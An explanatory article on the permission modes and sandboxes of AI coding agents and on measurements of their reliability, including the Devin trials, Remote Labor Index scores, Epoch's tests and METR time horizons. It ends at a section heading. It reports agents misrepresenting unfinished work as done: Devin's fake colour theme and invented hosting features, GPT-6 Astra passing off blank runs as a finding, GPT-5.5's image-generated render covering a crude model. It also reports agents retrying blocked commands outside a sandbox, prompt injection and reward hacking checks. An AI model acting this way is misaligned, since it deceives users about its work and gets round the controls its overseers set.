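# AI coding agents with broad system permissions: how reliable they are and what unrestricted access risks

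## What a coding agent can do on a computer, and who gives it permission

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model does software work on a computer. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the model reads and edits files, runs commands and checks the results until the task is done. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and its successor Antigravity CLI, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Most work directly on the developer's own machine.

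Older automatic programming tools only suggested text. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts coding tools into six levels, from autocomplete at level 0 to agents that start work on their own initiative at level 5. It identifies the steps to levels 3 and 4 as important for security. At level 3 the tool begins to run commands, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine or a connected service. At level 4 the human stops approving individual steps and looks only at the finished result. The level depends on how someone uses an agent, so the same agent is at level 2 when its user approves each change and at level 4 when it works unattended.

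Anyone who moves an agent up to level 4 is betting that it will finish the work without help and that the damage will be tolerable when it goes wrong. How bad the damage can get depends heavily on what the user's account can access, which is often more than the user has in mind.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. It acts on a computer through a surrounding program, which developers call the harness. The harness gives the model a list of tools, nearly always including the shell, a text interface for giving commands to the operating system. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out and returns the output to the model as text.

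In an example from Anthropic's developer guide, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file named `auth.ts`.

1. The harness sends the model this request, together with standing instructions and the list of tools.
2. The model asks to run `npm test`, the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests. The harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures.
3. The model asks to read `auth.ts` and the file that holds its tests. The harness returns the contents of both.
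4. The model asks for an edit to `auth.ts`, then for another run of `npm test`. This time all three tests pass.
5. The model writes a short message reporting the fix. The message contains no tool request, so the loop ends.

Codex works the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) reports that in longer jobs the model may make hundreds of tool requests before control returns to the user. The loop itself can run without a person, so a harness pauses for approval only if somebody added that step.

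The loop ends when the model writes a message without a tool request, whether or not the task is complete. In Anthropic's example the tests did pass, but the loop would also have ended if the model had edited the tests instead of the code, or had reported success too early.

A failed command or a refusal does not stop the loop either. When the harness denies a request, the model receives the denial as text and, as Anthropic notes, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not continue. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from this persistence, but it also means that when one method is blocked, the model may look for another.

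An agent can also lose track of a user's instructions during a long session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness periodically replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost when this happens. If a user types at the start that the agent must not touch production (the live systems and data that customers depend on), then two hours later that sentence may no longer be in the text the model reads.

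### What the agent inherits from its user

The operating system gives a command that the harness starts under the user's account the same rights as one the user types. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* says that "a shell command can do anything your user account can do", and lists installing packages, deleting files, pushing code and making network requests as examples.

On a developer's laptop, this access extends beyond the current project to other projects on the disk, personal documents, and whatever the office network offers to that machine. It also includes saved credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that give their holder access to a system. Docker's *YOLO Mode* (2026), a post by a company that sells sandboxing software, points to keys for logging in to remote servers, tokens, and the `.env` files in which projects often keep their database passwords. Command-line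 tools for cloud services usually save a token after the first login and reuse it for every later command, so an agent can run them without having to find a password.

A command can do serious damage without administrator rights. On Linux and macOS, the administrator account is called root and can change almost anything on the machine, but users do not need root rights to delete their own folders. A user can delete a file if they have write access to the directory that holds it, and users have write access to nearly all of their home directory. The command `rm -rf ~` deletes that whole directory, including photographs and unfinished work, without asking for a password or moving anything to a recycle bin. The limits on ordinary accounts protect the operating system and other accounts, but they do not protect a user's files from commands that run under that user's account.

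`sudo` runs a command with root's rights, which gives an agent access to the rest of the machine, including system files, other people's accounts and their saved credentials, disk formatting and the firewall. It normally requires a password, but many rented cloud servers come with a standard account that can use `sudo` without one. An agent working under that account can run commands as root just by putting `sudo` in front of them.

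A cloud credential lets an agent act beyond the machine it runs on. It takes effect on the provider's servers, where the laptop's file permissions and root access do not apply. An agent running under an ordinary account can delete a production database if it has a token with that right, but root access to the laptop is not enough without such a token. The token's rights are set by whoever created it, perhaps months earlier and for another purpose. Mistakes made this way are also harder to reverse. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but Anthropic says it cannot do this for databases, deployments and other remote systems.

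Coding agents normally stop to ask the user to approve an action before they take it, and most also have a bypass mode that turns these permission prompts off. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code will not start in bypass mode on Linux and macOS when it runs as root or under `sudo`. It skips that check inside a sandbox it recognises (an enclosed environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach).

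The refusal is sensible but narrow. It depends on which account starts Claude Code, and an ordinary account passes the check even though it has a home directory and cloud tokens. A second safeguard helps protect the home directory. Even in bypass mode, Claude Code asks the user before running an `rm` or `rmdir` command if it recognises the target as a critical path, such as the root of the file system, the home directory or the folder the agent is working in. In a terminal, the user has two minutes to answer before Claude Code denies the command and continues the session. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss some commands. It also covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, so a different program can still delete the same folder. Users can turn the check off with a setting whose name contains the words "even more dangerously skip permissions".

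### The levels of permission

In the strictest everyday setting, the agent may read files but needs the user's permission for nearly everything else. When Claude Code requests permission to run `npm test`, Anthropic's prompt shows the command with a short description. The user can approve the command, approve it and skip the prompt for later commands of that form, approve it and hand later decisions to an automatic reviewer, or refuse.

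The second of those answers creates an allow rule, a setting that lets a named kind of command run without a permission prompt. Claude Code saves the rule and applies it in future sessions. In Copilot CLI, where a deny rule overrides any allow rule, a user can allow every `git` command except `git push`. An allow rule can permit more than it seems to. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration names as its tests, so an agent that is free to edit the project can change what the approved command runs.

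Under automatic review, a second model decides whether to approve the agent's actions. In Claude Code's version, called auto mode, the agent can read files and make most edits inside the project without review, but most shell commands and network requests go to the reviewer. By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as deploying to production, overwriting the shared history of a code repository, and launching another agent with its approval prompts turned off. A vague approval from the user does not lift a block. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough, because Anthropic requires the user to name the branch as well. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

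A Codex agent normally works inside a sandbox, and its reviewer sees only the actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, chiefly requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that actions inside the sandbox continue without an extra review. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, does not require a sandbox, and without one the reviewer may be the only protection the user's files have against a bad command.

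Bypass mode removes both the permission prompts and the reviewer. Many developers turn the prompts off because there are so many of them, with Docker describing dozens for a single feature. Anthropic warns that the mode offers "no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions". Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that the agent reads. An agent has unrestricted access when it runs in bypass mode, outside any sandbox, with all the rights of the account it runs under.

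Each maker names these settings differently, and the names change quickly. The table follows the makers' documentation: Anthropic's for Claude Code, OpenAI's *权限* (the Chinese edition of its permissions guide) for the current Codex modes, Google's for Gemini CLI, GitHub's for Copilot CLI, and Cursor's *Run Modes* for Cursor. For Antigravity CLI, Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* shows the starting settings, and the other names come from a guide by the AI company Nous Research.

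| Product | Asks the user | In between | No prompts | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | acceptEdits; auto (the usual starting mode) | bypassPermissions, or `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | A separate setting |
| Codex | Ask for approval | Auto-review | Full access, or `--yolo` | On by default; Full access removes it |
| Gemini CLI | default | auto_edit | yolo | A separate setting, off by default |
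| Antigravity CLI | request-review | proceed-in-sandbox | always-proceed, or `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | A separate setting, off by default |
| Copilot CLI | Standard behaviour, no special name | Allow rules (`--allow-tool`) | `--allow-all`, or `--yolo` | A separate setting |
| Cursor | Allowlist, with an empty list | Auto-review (the default) | Run Everything | Run Everything does without it |

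The table includes Gemini CLI because companies still use it. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms that the company cut off free and consumer subscribers on 18 June 2026. Google promised continued access for business licences and paid keys in *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI*.

The defaults have also changed. When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described a product that by default asked for approval before every file write and shell command. Current versions start most interactive sessions in auto mode, and Cursor made its Auto-review the recommended default in May 2026. For new users of either product, permission therefore comes first from another model rather than from a person.

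### Turning off the prompts and turning off the sandbox

A coding agent's permissions depend on two settings that can be changed independently. In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox mode determines what a command can technically do, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask.

Codex normally starts with both the sandbox and approvals on. It works freely in the project folder, without network access, and asks before going further. If a user sets approvals to "never" and leaves the sandbox on, Codex stops asking, but a mistaken command can still write only to the project and to temporary folders. Codex also keeps the project's `.git` directory read-only in this setup. That directory holds the saved history of the code, so committed work should survive even if the agent wrecks the current copy.

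Claude Code in Manual mode without its sandbox is the reverse case. The user sees approval prompts, but an approved command can do anything the account it runs under can do, so the protection depends on how well the user reads each prompt. Turning off both the sandbox and the approval prompts gives an agent unrestricted access. OpenAI's *Sandbox* defines Codex's Full access as this combination.

People easily confuse the two switches, the sandbox and the approval prompts, and product terms add to the confusion. Codex's former `--full-auto` option turned off approval prompts but kept the agent in a sandbox limited to the project, though its name suggests unrestricted access. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) explains this in describing the option's final removal. A few days after that post, Docker still listed `--full-auto` beside Claude Code's bypass flag and Copilot's `--yolo`.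 Docker mentioned that a second Codex flag also removes the sandbox, but concluded that the flags behave the same despite their different names. A developer who chooses a flag that removes the sandbox could lose a home directory rather than just damage a project folder.

Even an active sandbox may not cover everything the agent does. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that the user connects from outside, for example through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for linking agents to other services), have to enforce their own limits. If such a tool can delete records in a remote database, the shell sandbox won't stop it. Claude Code, by default, allows the agent to retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and in bypass mode that retry can go ahead without a prompt. Anthropic offers a strict sandbox mode that prevents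 the retry, but a user who relies on an ordinary sandbox to make bypass mode safe has less protection than they think.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

Whether any of this is acceptable depends on how reliable the agent is, and that word covers at least three different things.

The most familiar measure is the completion rate, the percentage of tasks the agent finishes correctly. Benchmarks usually report it, and it matters most to someone deciding whether an agent is worth paying for.

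Agents with the same success rate can differ in consistency. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of tasks. The first always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth, so its user can learn which task not to give it. The second fails at each task one time in ten, at random, so its user can't be sure that any given run will succeed. The chance that it completes the same task five times in a row is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%.

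The third meaning concerns how rare the worst failures are and how much damage they do. A high completion rate is weak evidence about either, since failing to fix a test and deleting a home directory both count as one failed task. Rare failures are also hard to detect by testing. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agent does something destructive in one session out of a thousand. A trial of a hundred sessions would miss the problem about nine times in ten, but a company whose fifty developers each run twenty sessions a day would encounter it, on average, once every working day. Even after three hundred sessions without a destructive action, the true rate could still be as high as about one in a hundred, at the usual 95% confidence level.

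Wider permissions can raise an agent's completion rate, but on an ordinary laptop they also increase the damage its worst mistake could do. Copilot CLI has an autopilot mode, in which the agent keeps working without waiting for the user, and GitHub advises enabling all permissions for the best results. With limited permissions, Copilot automatically denies any request that needs approval, and some tasks may go unfinished. In the same documentation, GitHub strongly recommends using the allow-all options only in an isolated environment.

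## How much real work agents finished alone, from the Devin trial to the Remote Labor Index

AI agents could finish very few real jobs without help at the start of 2025, but the share has risen quickly since. One team gave an agent called Devin 20 tasks, and it completed 3. In October 2025, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, a much larger test, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of freelance projects. By November 2026, the best score on that test was 41.3%.

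These numbers come from two kinds of study. In the first, developers give an agent tasks from their own work and count how many it finishes. In the second, researchers collect jobs that someone has already paid a professional to do, and compare the agent's work with the professional's. Both come closer to measuring what a buyer wants to know than the usual software benchmark, in which the task is neatly defined and a program grades the answer.

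### What Cognition promised for Devin

Besides Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cursor, developers in 2025 could choose Replit Agent or Devin. Replit Agent built and hosted whole applications in the browser from a written description. Devin, from the start-up Cognition, took instructions through Slack and worked in its own computing environment, with a browser, a code editor and a shell.

Cognition presented Devin in March 2024 as a fully autonomous software engineer. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) recounts that the company promised an agent that could learn new technologies, debug mature code, deploy full applications and even train AI models. Cognition also reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. That was about three times the previous best, but it left roughly six in seven problems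 unsolved.

Cognition also published a video of Devin doing a paid job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Carl Brown, a veteran software developer with a YouTube channel, disputed the video in April 2024. According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, he said that Devin had not done the advertised job, and that it had created errors in its own code and then fixed them. The person who posted the advertisement later released a video supporting Brown. Devin went on general sale that December for $500 a month, which let outsiders try it on their own work.

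### Answer.AI's month with Devin

Husain and colleagues at the AI research lab Answer.AI spent a month testing Devin. They chose tasks from their own work rather than at random, and the person who had set a task usually judged the result. The first two attempts went well, but results got much worse when they tried a wider range of jobs. Of the 20 tasks, 3 succeeded, 14 failed and 3 had unclear results.

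| Kind of task | Success | Failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Change an existing project | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last row shows that Devin failed every task that involved changing existing code. This result probably matters most to a working developer, since so much software work involves doing that.

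In one early success, Devin copied data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. It read the documentation for both services and guided its user through the menus where Google issues credentials. The job took about an hour, including a few minutes of the user's time. For the third success, a team member had asked for research on how to build a chat bot, with snippets of code for testing. The code was not entirely correct, but the team member counted the task as a success because the plan was useful.

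Devin's failures were often slow and hard to spot. One team member asked it to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that does not support this. Devin never reported that the task was impossible, but kept trying for more than a day and invented features that Railway does not have. Answer.AI classed the result as "unclear" because nobody could have done the task as written. An agent loop has no natural stopping point on an impossible task unless the model recognises that it is impossible, and in early 2025 a user might not find out until the next day.

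In another task, the team asked for a minimal example of a colour theme for DaisyUI, a library of web page components. Devin sent back a link to a page with various buttons, and the page looked right. When the user tried to modify the theme, they found that it did nothing and that the colours on the page were the library's defaults. A user who only looked at the page would have counted the task as a success.

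A third team member asked Devin for a feature to check what users typed against values in a database. After spending several hours on Devin's attempts, they gave up and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes.

The team also could not predict which tasks would succeed, and tasks that resembled the early successes failed. This inconsistency was arguably a bigger problem than the low completion rate. Johno Whitaker, one of the three testers, saw no niche for Devin because the tasks small enough for it were faster to do without it, and larger ones would probably fail.

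### How much a trial of 20 tasks can show

Three successes in 20 tasks is a 15% success rate. TweakTown's headline figure of 85% failure counts the unclear results as failures. If the 20 tasks had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 3% to 38%. So the trial can't distinguish an agent that finishes one job in 20 from one that finishes one in three.

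The Devin trial does count against stronger claims. If Devin could finish half of such tasks, a team would see three or fewer successes in only about one of every 780 trials of 20 tasks.

But these were Answer.AI's tasks, and several depended on programming tools that the team builds itself. Devin could not correctly complete the basic set-up for one of them, nbdev, a system for writing software in notebooks, although it had the documentation. An agent might do better with a more widely used tool. The testers also had less trouble with Cursor, where the developer steers more. When Devin got stuck on a job that involved generating made-up data and uploading it to a monitoring service, they finished it with Cursor, one step at a time. Some of the failures therefore came from leaving the agent to work alone rather than from tasks that were beyond any AI of the time.

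A second small trial had similar results. An engineer at Liquid AI gave Devin ten tasks on the firm's chat application and described the outcome in *Testing Devin* (2024). Devin succeeded fully on one task and partly on another, at a total cost of $212. The full success was the simplest of the ten tasks, a stand-in database for use in tests.

Four months later the same engineer was paying $500 a month for Devin to work on personal projects. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares using the agent to giving each engineer three to five interns, with five about the limit because a human still has to finish the work. The engineer still did not think Devin was reliable, reporting that it failed when tasks became slightly more complex and could fail even at tasks that seemed routine. An agent that rarely finishes anything alone can still be worth paying for if someone is willing to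 finish its work, but Cognition had advertised a different product.

### The Remote Labor Index of October 2025

Trials of 10 or 20 tasks were too small to settle how much real work agents could finish alone. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, built a larger test from complete freelance projects, introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Each project included the client's brief, the input files and the work that a professional had delivered.

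The 240 projects in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* came from 358 freelancers on Upwork. The researchers started with 550 projects and discarded those that were incomplete, hard to reproduce or not of professional quality. They left out work that needs physical labour, conversation with a client or months of follow-up. Half of the projects took the human more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. The median price was $200.

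Each agent received the brief and the files, and had a budget of up to $30 per project. Trained evaluators compared its work with the professional's and judged whether it satisfied the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. They scored it 1 if it failed, 2 if it met that standard and 3 if it exceeded it. Three evaluators judged each piece of work independently, and the majority decided. Scale AI reports 94.4% agreement among them. The headline figure, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects that scored 2 or 3.

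This standard is demanding and gives no partial credit. An agent's work that needs ten minutes of repair counts the same as an empty file, though a real client might accept something a little worse than the professional's version for a tenth of the price. On the other hand, the projects come with everything the worker needs, and the requirements don't change midway.

When the Remote Labor Index launched, the best agent was Manus, a general-purpose agent, which scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.08%, GPT-5 scored 1.67% and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.83%. Only four projects separated first from last, so the ranking meant very little, but the scores were clearly low overall.

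Scale AI sorted the rejected work by what was wrong with it, and a single deliverable could have more than one fault:

- 45.6% was of poor quality, at the level of an amateur or a child.
- 35.7% was incomplete, for example a video that stopped early or a set of files with some missing.
- 17.6% had technical faults, such as corrupt or empty files.
- 14.8% was inconsistent, as when the design of a house changed from one 3D view to the next.

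A person would notice many of these faults on opening the file, but the agents submitted the work anyway, much as Devin had delivered a colour theme that did nothing.

The Remote Labor Index is a weaker measure of programming ability than its prominence in debates about coding agents suggests, because its projects include architecture, animation, product design and audio as well as web applications and data analysis. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, group it with tests of non-coding work. They expect higher scores to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for even a very high score to mean that a whole profession could run without people. The 2.5% figure measures how agents handled varied professional work in 2025, and their rate on ordinary programming jobs was probably higher.

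### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scores rose slowly at first. The best published result before the summer of 2026 was 4.17%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Then the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for three newer models, which all beat every earlier one. Claude Fable 5 roughly doubled the next-best score. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November with a comparison that put it at 41.3%.

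| Published | Agent or model | Projects a client would accept |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

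The July figure for Fable 5 changed slightly after publication. *AISN #76*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, gave 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of the rest.

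Part of the rise comes from changes the testers made to the set-up. In 2025 they ran most models in a general research harness. In July 2026 they ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, the programs developers use, and added a tool for clicking and typing in ordinary applications. Each agent had a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor if the job needed one. The budget rose from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, whose text costs more to generate.

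The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent as a critic because the working agents were too optimistic about their own output. The critic opened the finished files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The Center found that this criticism improved results.

The rise from 4.17% to 15.8% therefore has several causes, and the published scores aren't enough to separate them. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner because both worked under nearly the same conditions in the same program. The mix of causes may not matter much to prospective users, who can buy the newer model and add a critic too. It matters more for forecasts, because fixing a poor set-up can raise the score only once.

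By November the gain was too large for the set-up alone to explain. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) singles out the Remote Labor Index as the improvement that shows the model can do tasks that were previously impossible. But the cheaper Opus 5.5 still scored higher on two other tests, in which a judge grades the finished document. The model's score of 41.3% on the Index also means that a reasonable client would send back nearly six projects in ten.

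### Work that only looks finished

As agents improved, their failures became harder to see. One project in the Remote Labor Index asked for a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it submitted with the picture was a crude, untextured block. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right program.

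The Center for AI Safety ran into this problem when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It built a judge that inspected the files, and adjusted the judge's threshold until its verdicts matched those of humans on four earlier agents, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. It then applied the judge to models that had not been used to set the threshold. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from humans, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overestimated how much of their work was acceptable.

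The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging such work takes the same skills as doing it. If an AI worker makes mistakes because it uses design software badly, an AI judge that also uses it badly will miss them.

This matters to anyone who leaves an agent to work alone and reads its closing report. The agent's claim that it has finished and a second model's review can both be wrong in the same direction. The second model's criticism can still improve the work, as it did in the July tests, but its approval is weaker evidence that the work is done.

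According to a July finding, agents on the Remote Labor Index did not fail more often on projects that had taken humans longer, which complicates the common assumption that long jobs are riskier. The agents failed to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but took only minutes on some coding that would take a person hours. Within programming, where the research group METR made its measurements, longer tasks do tend to be harder for agents.

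### A research group tries to automate itself

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested agents on its own staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried to hand parts of his job over to AI, and it failed every task. The group then built a broader test of six models on 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

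Staff graded the output with a rubric listing what a human employee's work would have to get right. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised the result of every task. Hong and colleagues also warn that the models may have earned their marks on the easier items.

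In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as an important discovery about what the models could do. A reader of the write-up who couldn't see the settings could easily have believed it. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart too crowded to communicate its point, whereas a human designer had drawn a simple one.

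The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement or finding a pattern in examples. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee.

Fable 5.2 can satisfy a client on 41% of freelance projects and still not meet Epoch's standard, partly because a freelance brief has to make sense to a stranger, whereas Epoch's tasks depend on how Epoch does things. The choice of tasks also contributes to the gap. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Agents will keep failing a test that drops whatever they can already do. The result is still informative about the remaining tasks, but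 it understates how much work has already been automated.

On two other tests of long professional tasks, the best agents score above 41%, but nearly finished work can still fail. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 workflows from 55 lines of business, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code passes 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex passes 42.6%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* list a higher top result, 75.5%, for tasks in banking, corporate law and consulting. Brand and Burnham had listed an earlier version of that test among those with tasks too neatly defined to represent a whole job.

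### Long unsupervised coding in late 2026

Programming has an advantage over most office work because a program can often check the result. Nearly all of the longest unsupervised jobs that companies described in 2026 relied on such checks.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means it rewrote the proof as code that a program can check step by step. According to Hinchcliffe, the system used roughly 1,000 agents. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the agents did not have to find a new one, but they had to write an enormous amount of code without a single gap.

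No human had to read that code to know whether it was right, because the checker would have rejected the proof if an agent had made a false step or claimed to have finished early. The result shows how much agents can do alone when a checker catches their errors. Few commercial projects have such a checker, and these conditions are about as favourable as they get for leaving agents alone. Anthropic also says that the model helped its engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations, in which engineers move a large program to new underlying technology. That is a more modest claim than saying the model did the work alone.

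Most available accounts of agents working on ordinary company software are customer stories, chosen by vendors. Vorwerck (2026) collected three for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*. In one, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, let an agent run from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests (proposed code changes for colleagues to review) in the morning. Vorwerck does not say how many of the pull requests Nuro accepted.

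Nuro uses these overnight runs for problems where the agent can measure its progress with a score many times a night. The agent looks at cases where the driving software missed something, drafts a change, runs an experiment and checks whether the score has gone up. Another team at the company does the same to reduce a program's memory use. Devin had no such score to check when it spent a day on an impossible deployment.

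The same customers don't let the agent do everything on its own. Zhou checks each review that Claude Code writes of a colleague's code before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, verifies every step by hand when a session involves production systems. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured the agent to get approval before messaging other people. Anthropic picked these customers because they like the product, so their caution is more informative than their praise.

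Measures of work volume are weaker evidence of reliability. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research*, relays OpenAI's report that its coding agents log 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. The ratio is evidence of how much work the company now gives to agents, but it counts a day that produces nothing the same as a day that produces a finished feature.

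Experienced users' impressions have changed a great deal since Answer.AI's month-long trial of Devin. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on practical tasks. It called the model one of a new class of fully capable AI engineers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged that Fable 5.2 often performs at the level of a human expert but is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Mollick adds that the gaps are harder to describe because they no longer consist of simple errors. They are presumably also harder to catch for someone who did not watch the agent work.

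## METR's measurements of how long a task an agent can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the programming tasks they can complete. It times human experts on a set of tasks, gives agents the same tasks, and works out the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. This horizon was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. Press reports on METR's newest tests, from November 2026, put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week.

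An agent that fails half the time is hard to leave unsupervised, so METR also calculates an 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. It is much shorter than the 50% horizon, and for Opus 4.6 it was a little over an hour.

### Timing people and agents on the same tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. Someone who has never seen a test learns little from a score of 60% on it, but most people have some idea of what a colleague can do in two hours.

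The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each is self-contained, and a program can check whether the result is right.

METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience to measure how long tasks take a person. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and attempts failed when the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable human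 time for a task, a researcher or other expert estimates one.

An agent then attempts each task six times in a harness such as Claude Code or Codex, with limits on time and on how much text it can process. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also describes a check for reward hacking, which is when an agent passes by exploiting the grading program instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

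The time horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent can also work all night on something a person would finish in an hour. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a single 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

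METR also bases its task times on testers who, like a new employee or a freelancer, know nothing of the code when they start. Someone who has worked on that code for years might finish a "two-hour" task in far less time, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can replace two hours of that person's work.

### The curve and the formula

METR fits a separate curve to each agent's results. The curve gives the probability p that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a human t hours:

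p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit gives the other two numbers, h and β. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β is the steepness of the curve. If β is large, the agent succeeds at nearly every task shorter than h and fails at nearly every longer one, whereas if β is small, success falls gradually and the agent fails fairly often even on tasks much shorter than h.

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

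horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A hypothetical agent might have h = 10 hours and β = 0.6. At 80% success, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. Raising that to the power 1/0.6 gives about 0.099, and multiplying by ten hours gives an 80% horizon of about one hour. At 99% success, 1/p − 1 is about 0.0101, and the same steps give a 99% horizon of about 17 seconds.

| Success rate | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1 |
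|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 90% | 15 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| 99% | 17 seconds | 6 minutes |

The two agents in the table have the same 50% horizon, but at a 99% success rate one can handle tasks about 20 times as long as the other. The 50% horizon alone therefore leaves out much of what a user needs to know before letting an agent work unsupervised. The first agent is fairly realistic, since its 50% and 80% horizons are close to those METR found for Opus 4.6.

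METR's suite contains about 80 families of similar tasks, with up to 20 tasks in each. To stop large families from dominating the fit, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine tasks has three times the total weight of a family with one task.

### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

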